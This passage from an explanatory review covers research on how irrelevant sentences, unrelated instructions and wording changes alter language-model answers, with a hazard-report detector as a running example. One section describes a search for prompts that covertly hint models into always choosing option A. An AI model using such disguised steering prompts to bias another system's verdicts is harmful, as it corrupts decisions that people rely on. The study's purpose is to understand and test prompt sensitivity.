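Math problems have known answers, so an experimenter can tell whether an irrelevant sentence made a model's answer wrong or just different. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) created many variations of 100 grade-school math problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added. For example, they added a sentence about the age of Claire's father to a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire.

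The main model tested was OpenAI's code-davinci-002. With one worked example in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% when an irrelevant sentence was added. It solved only 6% of the problems correctly in every version, each with a different irrelevant sentence. A common mistake was using a number from the irrelevant sentence in the calculation.

The fall from 95.0% is probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, so some of the original successes were lucky, and almost any change to the text would have turned a few of them into failures. Comparing different kinds of added sentences avoids this problem. Accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic, such as one about shoe size, and 63.1% when it fit the topic of the problem. For the appliance maker, a stray remark about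 honey may therefore do less harm than an irrelevant remark about toasters.

Shi and colleagues found that a redundant instruction partly offset the harm from irrelevant facts. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8% when they told the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, which any math problem already implies.

Later tests used far more irrelevant text. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) tested 13 models on grade-school problems. For ten of the models, they also added encyclopedia pages, financial statements and news articles after the question, filling up to 90% of the model's context window. GPT-4o then answered about 35 fewer of the 56 questions correctly. The reasoning model o1-preview answered only about two fewer correctly, a difference that could easily be chance because the researchers drew new questions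 for each test and usually ran each test once.

Those results are poor evidence of how a single irrelevant fact affects a model. The models gave no answer in about 30% of the runs with the long documents, often because they got stuck repeating themselves. The prompt also introduced the documents as context that "you may find useful", so a model that tried to use them was following a hint. When the researchers instead had each model add harmless background to the question itself, such as making Claire a fitness enthusiast, the average drop was 7%, and GPT-4o showed no drop.

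Neither study increased the amount of irrelevant material gradually, but *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for doing so. The benchmark represents each problem as a network of quantities, which lets researchers set the number of distracting facts separately from the number of solution steps.

### Recent models

Recent reasoning models lose much less accuracy, even on harder problems. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five models from 2025 and 2026 on 400 Olympiad-level math problems, presented either alone or after a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays.

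| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |

The models whose reasoning shortened the most also lost the most accuracy. This pattern was less consistent on graduate-level science questions, but the same models were at the extremes. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6% for gpt-oss-120b and stayed at 89.6% for Gemini.

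The irrelevant passage didn't seem to confuse the models. Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning of an older model, Qwen3-32B, on easier problems and found only brief remarks that the passage was irrelevant. With the passage in the prompt, Qwen3-32B wrote 12% less before its first candidate answer and 36% less after it, when it would normally double-check.

To test this more directly, the researchers cut off the end of the reasoning and had the model continue from there. With no added text in the prompt, the model finished within 64 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) in 21% of cases. With 16,000 tokens of added text, it finished that quickly in 46%. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so the added text must have made the model stop checking sooner.

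A much shorter addition, of 128 tokens, still raised the share to 26%. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *The Intrusion Pathway* that even "Computers are useful" lowered the score for "Berlin" as the capital of Germany in small models not trained as assistants. Irrelevant numbers that suggest a calculation can still mislead stronger models, as the car-wash questions showed.

These results don't give a false positive rate, because open-ended math problems have no "yes" answer for the model to favor. The closest equivalent in a yes/no task would be a weaker ability to tell "yes" cases from "no" cases. A model that checks its verdict less will presumably keep more of its first guesses, and whether the errors among them are mostly false positives or false negatives will depend on the model and the task.

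### Instructions that don't fit the task

Unlike an irrelevant fact, an irrelevant instruction is a request for the model to do something. Early research found that the content of an instruction could matter surprisingly little. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2022) tested models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts described the task correctly, some put an unrelated sentence between the two being compared, and others described a different task, such as judging whether the sentiment was positive.

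Models trained on a few examples did about as well with an unrelated sentence as with a proper instruction, regardless of the number of examples. They did worse with prompts that described a very different task when they had 8 to 128 examples. The models may have learned the task from the examples alone. But models already trained to follow instructions often did well with irrelevant or misleading prompts even without examples.

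Newer models follow odd instructions, which can indirectly affect their answers. Chatziveroglou and colleagues added lines such as "Add the name of a color before every adjective" to math problems. The number of correct answers fell by 8.5% on average, but it did not fall for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In one case, an irrelevant instruction even helped. A model had answered 11 to a problem about how far someone walked, but the correct answer was 13. When the prompt told it to end every sentence with an exclamation mark, it wrote out the calculation in sentences and got 13. The exclamation marks themselves presumably had nothing to do with the math, but the instruction led the model to write sentences that included the steps.

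### Searching for unrelated prompts that work

Most experiments pick an irrelevant line and measure its effect. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, did the reverse and searched for unrelated prompts that had the effect they wanted. They ran the search separately for each model and benchmark:

1. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes 24 prompts that have nothing to do with the task on the surface. They may describe a ritual, a character or a style, but must still ask for an answer to the user's question.
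2. A filter rejects any prompt with a forbidden word. For math problems, these include "equation", "calculate" and "number".
3. The model under test answers a batch of training questions with each prompt, and the five prompts with the highest accuracy survive.
4. Qwen3.5-27B rewrites the survivors into 24 new prompts, which go through the same filter and scoring. This happens three times, each time with mostly new questions.
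5. The best prompts compete on a separate set of questions, and the winner gets its final score on test questions that played no part in the search.

For grade-school math on Qwen3.5-27B, the winner was about an archivist who burns a scroll until a single symbol is left. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks covering math, science, medicine, murder mysteries and general knowledge. "Step by step" is the request to reason before answering, and PromptWizard is a program that improves a prompt for a particular task.

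| Model | Unrelated prompt | Step by step | PromptWizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.7% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 37.7% | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 57.8% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2% | 59.8% | 68.0% |

The gain over step-by-step prompting was large for the two bigger models, small for Llama and absent for the smallest Qwen model. Batorski and colleagues conclude that prompts unrelated to a task can systematically steer a model. But all of their comparison prompts asked for a particular way of working, such as planning first or rereading the question. Without a neutral prompt that only asks for the answer, it's unclear whether the archivist prompt improved the results or the other prompts worsened them.

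### The limit on answer length

A limit on output length probably explains much of the gain. The researchers cut off every answer at 256 tokens, about 190 words, and a request to reason step by step encourages the kind of text that this limit cuts off. Rodionov and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B normally writes about 1,660 tokens for a problem from the competition-math benchmark MATH-500, even with its separate thinking mode turned off.

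The scores on that benchmark fit this explanation. In Rodionov and colleagues' test, the instruction-tuned OLMo 3 (7B) solved 91.2% of the problems, averaging 925 tokens per answer. Under the 256-token limit, it solved 29.0% with step-by-step prompting and 38.7% with the unrelated prompt. The second test's smaller sample, 100 of the 500 problems, can't account for a gap of more than 50 points.

The winning prompts also contain many instructions to be brief. Many include instructions to describe nothing, mention no alternatives and finish with a line that starts with "Final answer:". If the length limit cuts an answer off before that line, a scoring program may find no answer to score. The unrelated prompts would then win partly because they keep answers short enough to include the final line.

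The strongest evidence comes from a second search, which looked for one prompt per model that would work on all seven benchmarks. For Qwen3.5-27B, the best prompt was an "output filter" that "removes all conversational elements, context, and justification". It averaged 73.3%, as good as the seven separate prompts. An instruction to give only the answer has no math or medical content, but it is relevant to the task when long answers get cut off.

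Batorski and colleagues also tried prompts made mostly of gibberish. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with these prompts, compared with 54.4% with the readable unrelated prompts and 41.1% with the best ordinary one. The researchers credit the prompts' structure, but the gibberish prompt they print still contains readable phrases such as "No extra text" and "Stop now", along with the "Final answer:" line, so it too includes instructions to answer briefly.

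Shorter answers may not fully explain the gain. The winning prompt for competition math on Qwen3.5-27B asks for a description of a candlelit writing room, which should use up tokens, yet it scored 46.0%, compared with 33.0% for step-by-step prompting and 50.7% for the output filter. Batorski and colleagues checked prompt length but not whether answer length explained the gain. Repeating the test with a much higher token limit, and with "Give only the final answer" as a comparison, would mostly settle the question.

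### Steering toward the first option

The researchers also searched for prompts that would make a model choose option A regardless of the question. This is closer to the problem of false positives, because if option A meant "flag", a model that always chose it would have 100% recall and a 100% FPR.

| Model and benchmark | "Always pick the first answer" | Prompt found by the search |
|---|---|---|
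| Qwen3.5-27B, graduate-level science | 92.2% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, elementary science | 89.9% | 99.9% |
| OLMo 3 (7B), elementary science | 24.4% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), elementary science | 35.2% | 81.5% |

The percentages are the share of answers that were "A". Answer extraction is unlikely to explain the differences, because Batorski and colleagues added the "Final answer:" requirement to the direct command as well.

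These prompts aren't really irrelevant, though, because the model that wrote them was instructed to hint at the first option without naming it. The list of forbidden words covered the subject of the questions but not words like "first". The printed example describes a cave in which only the first breath makes a visible cloud, and adds that among the options "the first one is the only presence felt". A person who read this prompt before a multiple-choice test would probably take it as a hint to choose the first option.

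Gibberish was much less effective here, getting Qwen3.5-27B to choose "A" on 56.7% of the graduate-level questions, compared with 99.7% for the readable prompts. This suggests that the hint worked largely through its meaning. Vaguer hints were weaker still. When the researchers searched for prompts that would make this model answer math problems with a prime number, it did so 15.4% of the time, compared with 65.7% when they asked for a prime number directly.

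### What a search can prove

A successful search proves that a prompt with a large effect exists, but not how common such prompts are, because it discards those with little effect. Each search here tried about 96 candidates. If only one unrelated prompt in 50 had a large effect, 96 random tries would still find at least one about 86% of the time, and these searches did better than random by building on their best candidates.

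The final scores come from fresh questions, so the effects are not just lucky picks. But they are often specific to one model and task. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored only 37.8% on grade-school math with the prompt that brought OLMo to 89.7%, well below the 53.2% it reached with its own prompt. OLMo scored 14.2% on the math problems with the prompt found for medical questions, perhaps because that prompt contained an instruction to answer with the letter of an option.

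To measure the effect of an ordinary stray sentence, an experimenter would have to add many randomly chosen ones, one at a time, to the same yes/no task and report the change in recall and FPR for every one. The greetings and extra spaces that Salinas and Morstatter tested are closer to such a sample than sentences found by a search. Those additions changed hundreds of answers but barely affected accuracy.

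## What inside the model could produce the shift

An explanation of the extra false positives has to account for why more harmless cases move from "no" to "yes" than from "yes" to "no". Researchers developed most of the explanations below for changed answers in general and have rarely tested them on a yes/no detection task.

### The model as a function

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and the last token's hidden state in the final layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function of these numbers. Rewording a prompt moves the hidden state. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with a straight line that touches it at one point, estimates how much the output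 moves as a result:

change in log *p* ≈ *g* · Δ*h*

- *p* is the probability of one particular next token, such as "yes", and log is the natural logarithm.
- Δ*h* is the hidden state with the reworded prompt minus the hidden state with the original prompt.
- *g*, the gradient, has one number for each number in the hidden state. It gives the rate at which log *p* changes as that number increases.
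- The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers (real ones have hundreds or thousands). Suppose also that the appliance maker's model gave "yes" a probability of 40% for a harmless message. If *g* is (0.6, 0.8) and an added line moves the hidden state by (1.2, −0.5), log *p* changes by 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. This multiplies the probability by about 1.38, raising it to 55%, so the model now flags the message. The opposite move would lower the probability to 29%.

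The size of the change can't exceed the length of *g* times the length of Δ*h*, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, this limit is 1 × 1.3 = 1.3. Liu and Chu's explanation depends on this limit. If two prompts with the same meaning had nearly the same hidden state, the limit would be close to zero and the model's outputs would have to be nearly the same. The outputs can differ more when the hidden states are far apart, because the limit is then higher.

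Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 versions of the prompt for each question. Some versions contained a redundant detail, such as "You are a very helpful AI assistant." In Llama 3.2 (3B), the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank across the layers, but the ceiling still rose. They also trained an image classifier, which instead mostly moved pictures of the same class closer together until its last stage. They conclude that language models spread out prompts that should stay close.

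The comparison with the image classifier is weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1, which limits the distance between any two to 2, so a distance of 70 can only come from unscaled vectors. Hidden states usually get longer in later layers, so the distance between two prompts' hidden states could grow even if the angle between them did not.

To test whether the distance causes the differences in output, they replaced one prompt's hidden state with the one from a reworded version and let the model finish. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the right answer normally differed by 2.49 between two versions, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers cut the difference to 1.66, and replacing it three quarters of the way through cut it to 0.73, a factor of about 2. This result was close to guaranteed, because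 copying one prompt's internal state into the other makes them alike, and a later copy leaves fewer layers in which they can diverge again.

### Where the approximation fails

The straight-line approximation is accurate only for small moves. In the two-number example, a move of length 1.3 straight along *g* would multiply the 40% by 3.7 and give an impossible probability of 147%. The distances that Liu and Chu measured were large, and they acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors. Those errors carry over to the ceiling, so the true change could exceed it. A high ceiling also doesn't mean that the change is large.

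The study's measure of sensitivity also has a problem. Some of the 12 prompts end with "Answer:", which makes a letter the obvious next token, while others stop right after the last option. The measured difference may therefore partly reflect whether the model gives a letter immediately, rather than which letter it prefers. In one of the study's own checks, the log probability of a wrong option changed about as much as that of the right one, which fits this explanation. This effect may also help explain why, in all but two of the models, the right letter's score varied more with the prompt's wording than with the question.

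For a detector, the relevant quantity is the gap between "yes" and "no", which the same formula covers:

change in (log *p* of "yes" − log *p* of "no") ≈ (*g* for "yes" − *g* for "no") · Δ*h*

If an added line increases this gap by a similar amount for every message, it causes a threshold shift and more false positives. If it increases the gap for some messages and decreases it for others, the answers change in both directions. Liu and Chu measured lengths, which have no sign, so their account can explain why answers change but not why they would lean toward "yes".

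### Splitting a score among groups of words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examine which words in a question produce the answer. They hide some of the words, record the model's score, and repeat this for every combination of words. The score is the log-odds of the right answer, ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability the model gives that answer. It is 0 when *p* is 50%. They call the effect of a group of words an interaction. To calculate it, they take the score when only that group is visible, then subtract the score when every word is hidden and the effects of all smaller groups within it.

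The table shows an invented case in which the appliance maker's model is given the message "Toaster not smoking". The score is for "yes", the wrong answer.

| Words the model can see | Score for "yes" | Effect of exactly this group |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2.0 | (starting point) |
| toaster | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| not | −2.0 | 0 |
| smoking | 0 | +2.0 |
| toaster, not | −1.5 | 0 |
| toaster, smoking | +2.0 | +1.5 |
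| not, smoking | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| toaster, not, smoking | −1.5 | −2.5 |

With "toaster" and "smoking" visible, for example, the score is 4.0 above the starting point. The single words account for 2.5 of that, and the remaining 1.5 is the effect of the pair. The starting point and all seven effects add up to −1.5, the score for the whole message, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%.

Suppose an added line weakens the three-word effect from −2.5 to −0.5. The score rises to +0.5 and the probability to 62%, so the model flags a toaster that isn't smoking. Changes can also cancel each other out. If "smoking" fell by 1.0 and the pair "toaster, smoking" rose by 1.0, the score for the whole message would stay the same, and a reader who saw only the answer would not notice the changes.

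This kind of cancellation seems to be common. Qin and colleagues compared prompts that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. When the answer changed, about half of the strong effects switched sign, and at most 6.8% kept the same sign and roughly the same size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the strong effects switched sign, more than doubled or shrank by more than half.

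### Fifty models and four factors

Their metric, Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS), divides the change in each strong effect between two prompts by the effect's average size in the two. It then averages the results over effects, pairs of prompts and questions. An effect that goes from −2.5 to −0.5 scores 2.0 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33. Any effect that switches sign scores 2, the maximum.

The 50 open models tested had IPS scores between 1.268 (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and 1.752 (Mistral-7B-v0.3) on multiple-choice questions. Even the lowest score is what an effect would get if it shrank to less than a quarter of its size. These scores can exaggerate the impact of changing capital letters, because a modest effect that falls just below zero counts as much as a large one that reverses completely. The metric still measures something real, since models with lower IPS gave more consistent answers across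 prompts.

Four factors lowered it:

- **Instruction tuning:** almost all the models with this training had a lower IPS than their base versions.
- **Size:** within a series, larger models had a lower IPS.
- **Architecture:** models that use all their parameters for every token had a lower IPS than "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. This held when the number of parameters in use was similar.
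- **Solved examples:** adding them to the prompt lowered IPS, and for most models the first example helped most.

All four helped mainly with small groups of words, up to a third of the words in the question. They helped much less with groups of more than two thirds, which were already the least stable. The same patterns appeared with paraphrased prompts and open-ended questions. This fits the early finding by Sclar and colleagues that much of the sensitivity remains despite changes in model size, examples and tuning, since a model could improve on simple word combinations and still be unstable on complex ones.

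The effects of large word groups may be unstable partly because each one combines many scores. A three-word effect combines 8 scores, while a ten-word effect combines 1,024. If each score moved independently by about 0.1, the three-word effect would typically move by about 0.3 and the ten-word effect by about 3.2. Real scores don't move independently, but small changes can still add up in large groups.

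IPS doesn't measure false positives, because it scores the right answer and ignores the direction of each effect. Qin and colleagues treated the wording around the question as fixed background. Their method could be more useful for detection if it treated the added line as one more "word". The line's effect on its own, with the message hidden, would be the same for every message, so it would act as a threshold shift. Its joint effects with "smoking" or "not" would show whether it changed how the model interprets particular messages.

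### Learned links between sentence form and subject

A model may also use the grammatical form of a prompt as a clue to the answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a sentence's form as its sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If questions about geography usually have one form in the training data and questions about food have another, a model can learn to link the form to the subject. This link stops helping when someone asks about food in the form usually used for geography.

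To test this, they built a training set of 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organizations and creative works. Each type of fact had its own sentence form, but all the forms meant roughly "X is related to Y", so that the wording wouldn't reveal the subject. For example, facts about countries used "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They then trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on these sentences and checked how often each one completed a fact correctly. The table shows the results for the largest, a 13-billion-parameter model with instruction tuning.

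| Version of the sentence | Form used for this type of fact | Form from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different form | 84% | 50% |

The model completed most of the facts in the familiar form and fewer than half in a form from another subject, even though both sentences meant the same thing. Replacing words with synonyms in the familiar form made almost no difference, so the model had learned more than the exact words. Replacing words with antonyms changed what the sentence meant, but the model gave the same completion as often as before, so the sentence's form affected the completion more than its meaning did.

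The sequence of parts of speech in a question can prompt an answer only to a limited extent. Shaib and colleagues open with the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model answers "France". In their experiment, though, sentences of random words rarely got the expected answer, so the right sequence wasn't enough by itself. A sentence's grammatical form also perfectly predicted its topic in the training set, which isn't true of ordinary text. The experiment shows that models can learn links between form and topic, but not how strong those links are in a model with ordinary training.

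Shaib and colleagues looked for the same pattern in existing models, including on a task that classifies the sentiment of tweets. When the prompts used synonyms, OLMo 2 (7B)'s accuracy fell from 85% on "in-domain" forms to 48% on "cross-domain" forms, and GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 36%. But for these models, the researchers called a form in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, and cross-domain if it hadn't. A form that fails once will probably fail again with synonyms, so a gap would appear even if the model hadn't linked form to subject. The researchers call the GPT-4o result speculative because they don't know whether OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these prompts. They tested no reasoning models.

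This account could explain extra false positives if some sentence forms mostly preceded "yes" in training. The false positive rate would then rise whenever an added line had such a form, and would stay high even if the line had different content words. Shaib and colleagues counted correct answers, so their results can't show whether the errors favored one label.

### Format and description

An earlier study, *Large Language Models Might Not Care What You Are Saying* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), went further and suggested that what a description says may hardly matter. It gave two models four solved translation examples and introduced each pair with a description, such as "examples with similar words" or "examples with similar syntax". Translations improved over a plain list of examples, and in most cases they also improved when the descriptions were swapped or contained random nouns,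 as in "similar nobody".

They then tried random nouns on nine other sets of questions, covering common sense, logic, math and made-up facts. With step-by-step reasoning, the nonsense descriptions matched or beat the plain prompt in 25 of 27 tests on three small models. GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either prompt.

These nine tests compared nonsense descriptions with no description, never with sensible ones, so they can't show that meaning makes no difference. They do show that the layout can help and that nonsense in it does little harm. The descriptions were also close to redundant, since a model can translate a sentence without being told how someone chose the examples. In most comparisons in the translation tests, the model gave the meaningful nouns no more attention than the random ones. Attention is the weight a model puts on earlier words when it processes later ones. This result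 hints that the nouns' meaning mattered little, but a word can get little attention and still affect the output.

In a newer study, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that content matters more than Tang and colleagues supposed. They examined attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one word to another. The output of some heads describes the task. When a model has to name the capital of Japan, for instance, their output translates into words such as "cities". In Llama 3.1 (8B), 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt stated the task in words or gave only solved examples. The two formats therefore led to much the same internal description of the task.

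The format affected how strongly these heads responded. Prompts that produced right answers activated more of the heads, and more strongly, than prompts that failed. Yang and colleagues fixed some of the failures by copying the average activity from successful prompts into failed ones and amplifying it. So a badly worded prompt can fail because the signal for the intended task is too weak, or because a competing task is mixed in. For example, when a prompt asked which company makes the "Bluesmobile", a car from a film, the model sometimes answered with the film's title.

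A competing task could in principle produce false positives. If the prompt mentions a forum about recalled products, the model may partly process whether the message belongs on that forum, and the answer may be "yes" even for a harmless message. Nobody has tested this. Yang and colleagues used simple tasks such as naming capitals and antonyms, so their results explain wrong answers but don't predict a bias toward "yes".

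### The assumption that whatever is mentioned is relevant

People expect each other's remarks to be relevant. The philosopher Paul Grice made this one of his rules of conversation, which *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) states as "Be relevant in your utterance." Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later argued that a listener presumes a remark is worth the effort of processing. If a colleague hands over a stack of messages and says "There was a recall last week", most people would assume the recall is related to the messages.

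Language models learn from text that people wrote under this rule, so they may have picked up the same presumption. That would explain why an irrelevant fact changes an answer, and in which direction. A remark about recalls suggests hazards, while a remark about customers exaggerating suggests the opposite. It would also explain why an irrelevant sentence did more harm in the math problems of Shi and colleagues when it fit the topic. A search found no direct test of this explanation on detection tasks, so it remains a hypothesis there.

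The closest experiment is in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), which asked models to choose whom to treat first in a medical emergency. Some prompts included a remark relevant to the decision, and others included an irrelevant remark with the same grammatical structure that mentioned the same group of people. If models treated every remark as relevant, both kinds should have shifted the choices equally. In all but one case, the relevant remarks shifted them more than twice as much. The exception was Llama 3.3 (70B) without reasoning, which reacted strongly to both. The irrelevant remarks still had some effect, which is consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis, that models discount irrelevant remarks too little.

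Irrelevant details seem to have little effect on models that rate the safety of text. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), adding completely irrelevant information barely changed the F1 score of most of these models. However, F1 could stay level if false positives rose while misses fell.

A model's prediction can also depend on a word that the model itself classifies as irrelevant. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) identified words whose removal changed a model's prediction, then asked the same model whether removing them would make a difference. Depending on the model and the questions, Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31% to 80% of these words, and Gemma models for 11% to 46%. Human annotators agreed that 87% of a sample of the words were unnecessary to the reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that a model uses a word only after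 judging it relevant, though a model's reports about itself may not accurately describe how it works.

### Repeated words and loose associations

A simpler mechanism doesn't require the model to assume that the details are relevant. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that models are more likely to output any word that appeared in the prompt, even a random one. Niu, Yuan and colleagues call this contextual entrainment. For example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the color of mangoes makes the model more likely to answer "Promotion". Such words normally had probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and including them in the prompt could make them 10 to 100 times more likely.

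Even after that increase, the stray word is seldom the model's top choice. On questions about capital cities, a distracting city rose from about 1,760th among the model's candidate words to about 40th, while the right answer stayed first. When Niu and colleagues switched off 36 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the distracting city fell back to about 1,290th, which is good evidence that these heads produce most of the effect.

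A yes/no task has only two likely answers, so a small shift toward one could matter more. If entrainment causes the shift, its direction should depend only on which words appear in the prompt. "Answer yes or no" contains both answers, so their effects should roughly cancel. Adding "Yes, honey keeps for years in a sealed jar" would shift the model toward "yes", while adding "The messages come from a forum about recalled products" should have no effect because it contains neither word. If the answers were "hazard" and "safe", a stray mention of hazards would likewise shift the model toward "hazard".

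The effect of model size depends on what the prompt contains. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, tested models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" raised the wrong answer's score by 9.69 in the smallest model but by only 2.30 in the largest. A random word in the prompt raised its own score by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. If only the score of "yes" rose by 1.97, the odds of "yes" against "no" would be multiplied by about 7. However, both model families tested date from 2023.

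*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measured how much more likely a model became to repeat a whole sentence from the prompt, across 26 models that included newer ones. This tendency declined with model size, which fits the result for false statements, since the sentences in this study also had a meaning. But the sentence's effect on other possible responses grew with size.

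One possible cause is loose association. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) found this effect, which they call semantic leakage, in 13 models. For example, a model that reads that someone likes yellow may say that person drives a school bus. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Smilga in which larger models leaked more. In the appliance maker's prompt, the word "recalled" could push the model toward "hazard" even if the messages have nothing to do with a recall. That would add false positives, but the studies measured leakage in free text, not in verdicts.

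Irrelevant content probably leaves the model's knowledge intact. In the small models that Kukreja and colleagues examined in *The Intrusion Pathway*, an irrelevant opening sentence left the information gathered about the question's subject, such as Germany, effectively unchanged. The irrelevant content joined that information at the point where the model predicts the next word.

### Telling the explanations apart

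Many of these accounts are compatible. The Taylor expansion and the interactions describe how a change in the prompt spreads through the model's calculations, whatever the cause. Entrainment, leakage and learned sentence forms could all operate in the same model, and their effects could add up. The relevance assumption also fits the base-rate explanation, since a label such as "a forum about recalled products" suggests more hazards only if the model treats it as describing these messages. The strong claims do conflict, because a model can't both ignore what a description says and treat every remark as a relevant fact.

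The appliance maker could separate the main candidates with four added lines, each tested on the same hazard reports and harmless messages:

1. "The messages come from a forum about recalled products."
2. The same sentence, introduced as text that a computer picked at random and that has nothing to do with the messages.
3. "The flowers come from a shop near painted houses", which has the same grammatical form as the first line.
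4. "Yes, honey keeps for years in a sealed jar."

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the FPR compared with the neutral prompt.

| If the cause is... | Forum | Forum, marked as random | Flowers | "Yes, honey..." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the line as information about the messages | up | no change | no change | no change |
| Leakage from words such as "recalled" | up | up | no change | no change |
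| A sentence form linked to "yes" | up | up | up | no clear prediction |
| Repetition of answer words | no change | no change | no change | up |

The notice about random text also adds to the prompt, so the experiment also needs a version with the notice followed by a harmless sentence. Several lines with each property would be better than one, because any single sentence may affect the answers for unrelated reasons. If the forum line raises the FPR and the notice removes only half of the increase, both relevance and leakage probably contribute.

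With an open model, the experimenter could also check whether the line changes the model's reading of a message or only its verdict. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) describes a way to read a judgment from a model's internal activity. It measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. When the researchers negated the question or reversed the meaning of the answers, AUROC fell by 0.127 for the model's verdicts but only 0.024 for the internal judgment.

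Nobody has yet used this method on added details. If the forum line led to more "yes" verdicts on harmless messages but left their internal scores unchanged, the cause would be in how the model turns a judgment into an answer. If the scores rose too, the line would have changed the judgment itself. The experimenter would have to compare the scores directly, because AUROC depends only on their order and would not change if the line raised every message's score by the same amount.

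## When added detail helps, and how much sensitivity is a measurement effect

Although many added lines caused trouble, there is a good case against cutting the appliance maker's prompt down to the bare question. Full instructions improved detection of extremist slang, and a short reminder to check feasibility helped models notice impossible requests. Some researchers also argue that prompt sensitivity comes mostly from uninformative prompts, weak models or poor scoring. If they are right, the company should write a longer prompt and worry less about irrelevant sentences.

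### Prompts with too little information

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of prompt, with ten prompts of each kind. For film reviews, a short prompt gave the review followed by an unfinished sentence such as "My feedback to the film is". A fuller prompt named the task and listed the permitted labels, "negative" and "positive". The first version, from February 2026, covered three datasets and three Llama models. A November revision extended this to seven datasets and five models with at most 13 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning.

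In the main test, the model's answer was whichever label had the highest probability as the next word. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 (8B), first for prompts that gave the labels an above-average probability, then for the rest.

| Task | Short prompts | Fuller prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 74.2% / 61.8% | 87.0% / 79.0% |
| Exam questions, 4 options | 52.7% / 22.4% | 57.2% / 56.1% |
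| News topics, 4 labels | 75.0% / 65.9% | 65.7% / 56.2% |

Fuller instructions shrank the gap between the two groups of prompts from 30 points to 1 on exam questions. On news topics, they lowered accuracy by more than 9 points and left the gap as wide as before. Pecher and colleagues also found that prompts with higher label probabilities tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.757 for Llama 3.1, 0.532 for Llama 3.2 (3B) and 0.337 for Llama 2 (13B).

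Some of the instability on exam questions probably comes from the scoring. In the weaker group of short prompts, the four answer letters had an average probability of about 0.02%, so the model would almost certainly have written something else. Comparing such small probabilities reveals little about what the model knows, and the resulting accuracy of 22.4% is below the 25% expected from guessing.

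Pecher and colleagues also looked for where in the model short prompts reduce performance. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the right label from the activity in each layer. In the February version, the probes did well in the middle layers whatever the prompt, then fell to about chance in the last layers. They concluded that a lack of information mainly affects the final layers and the output.

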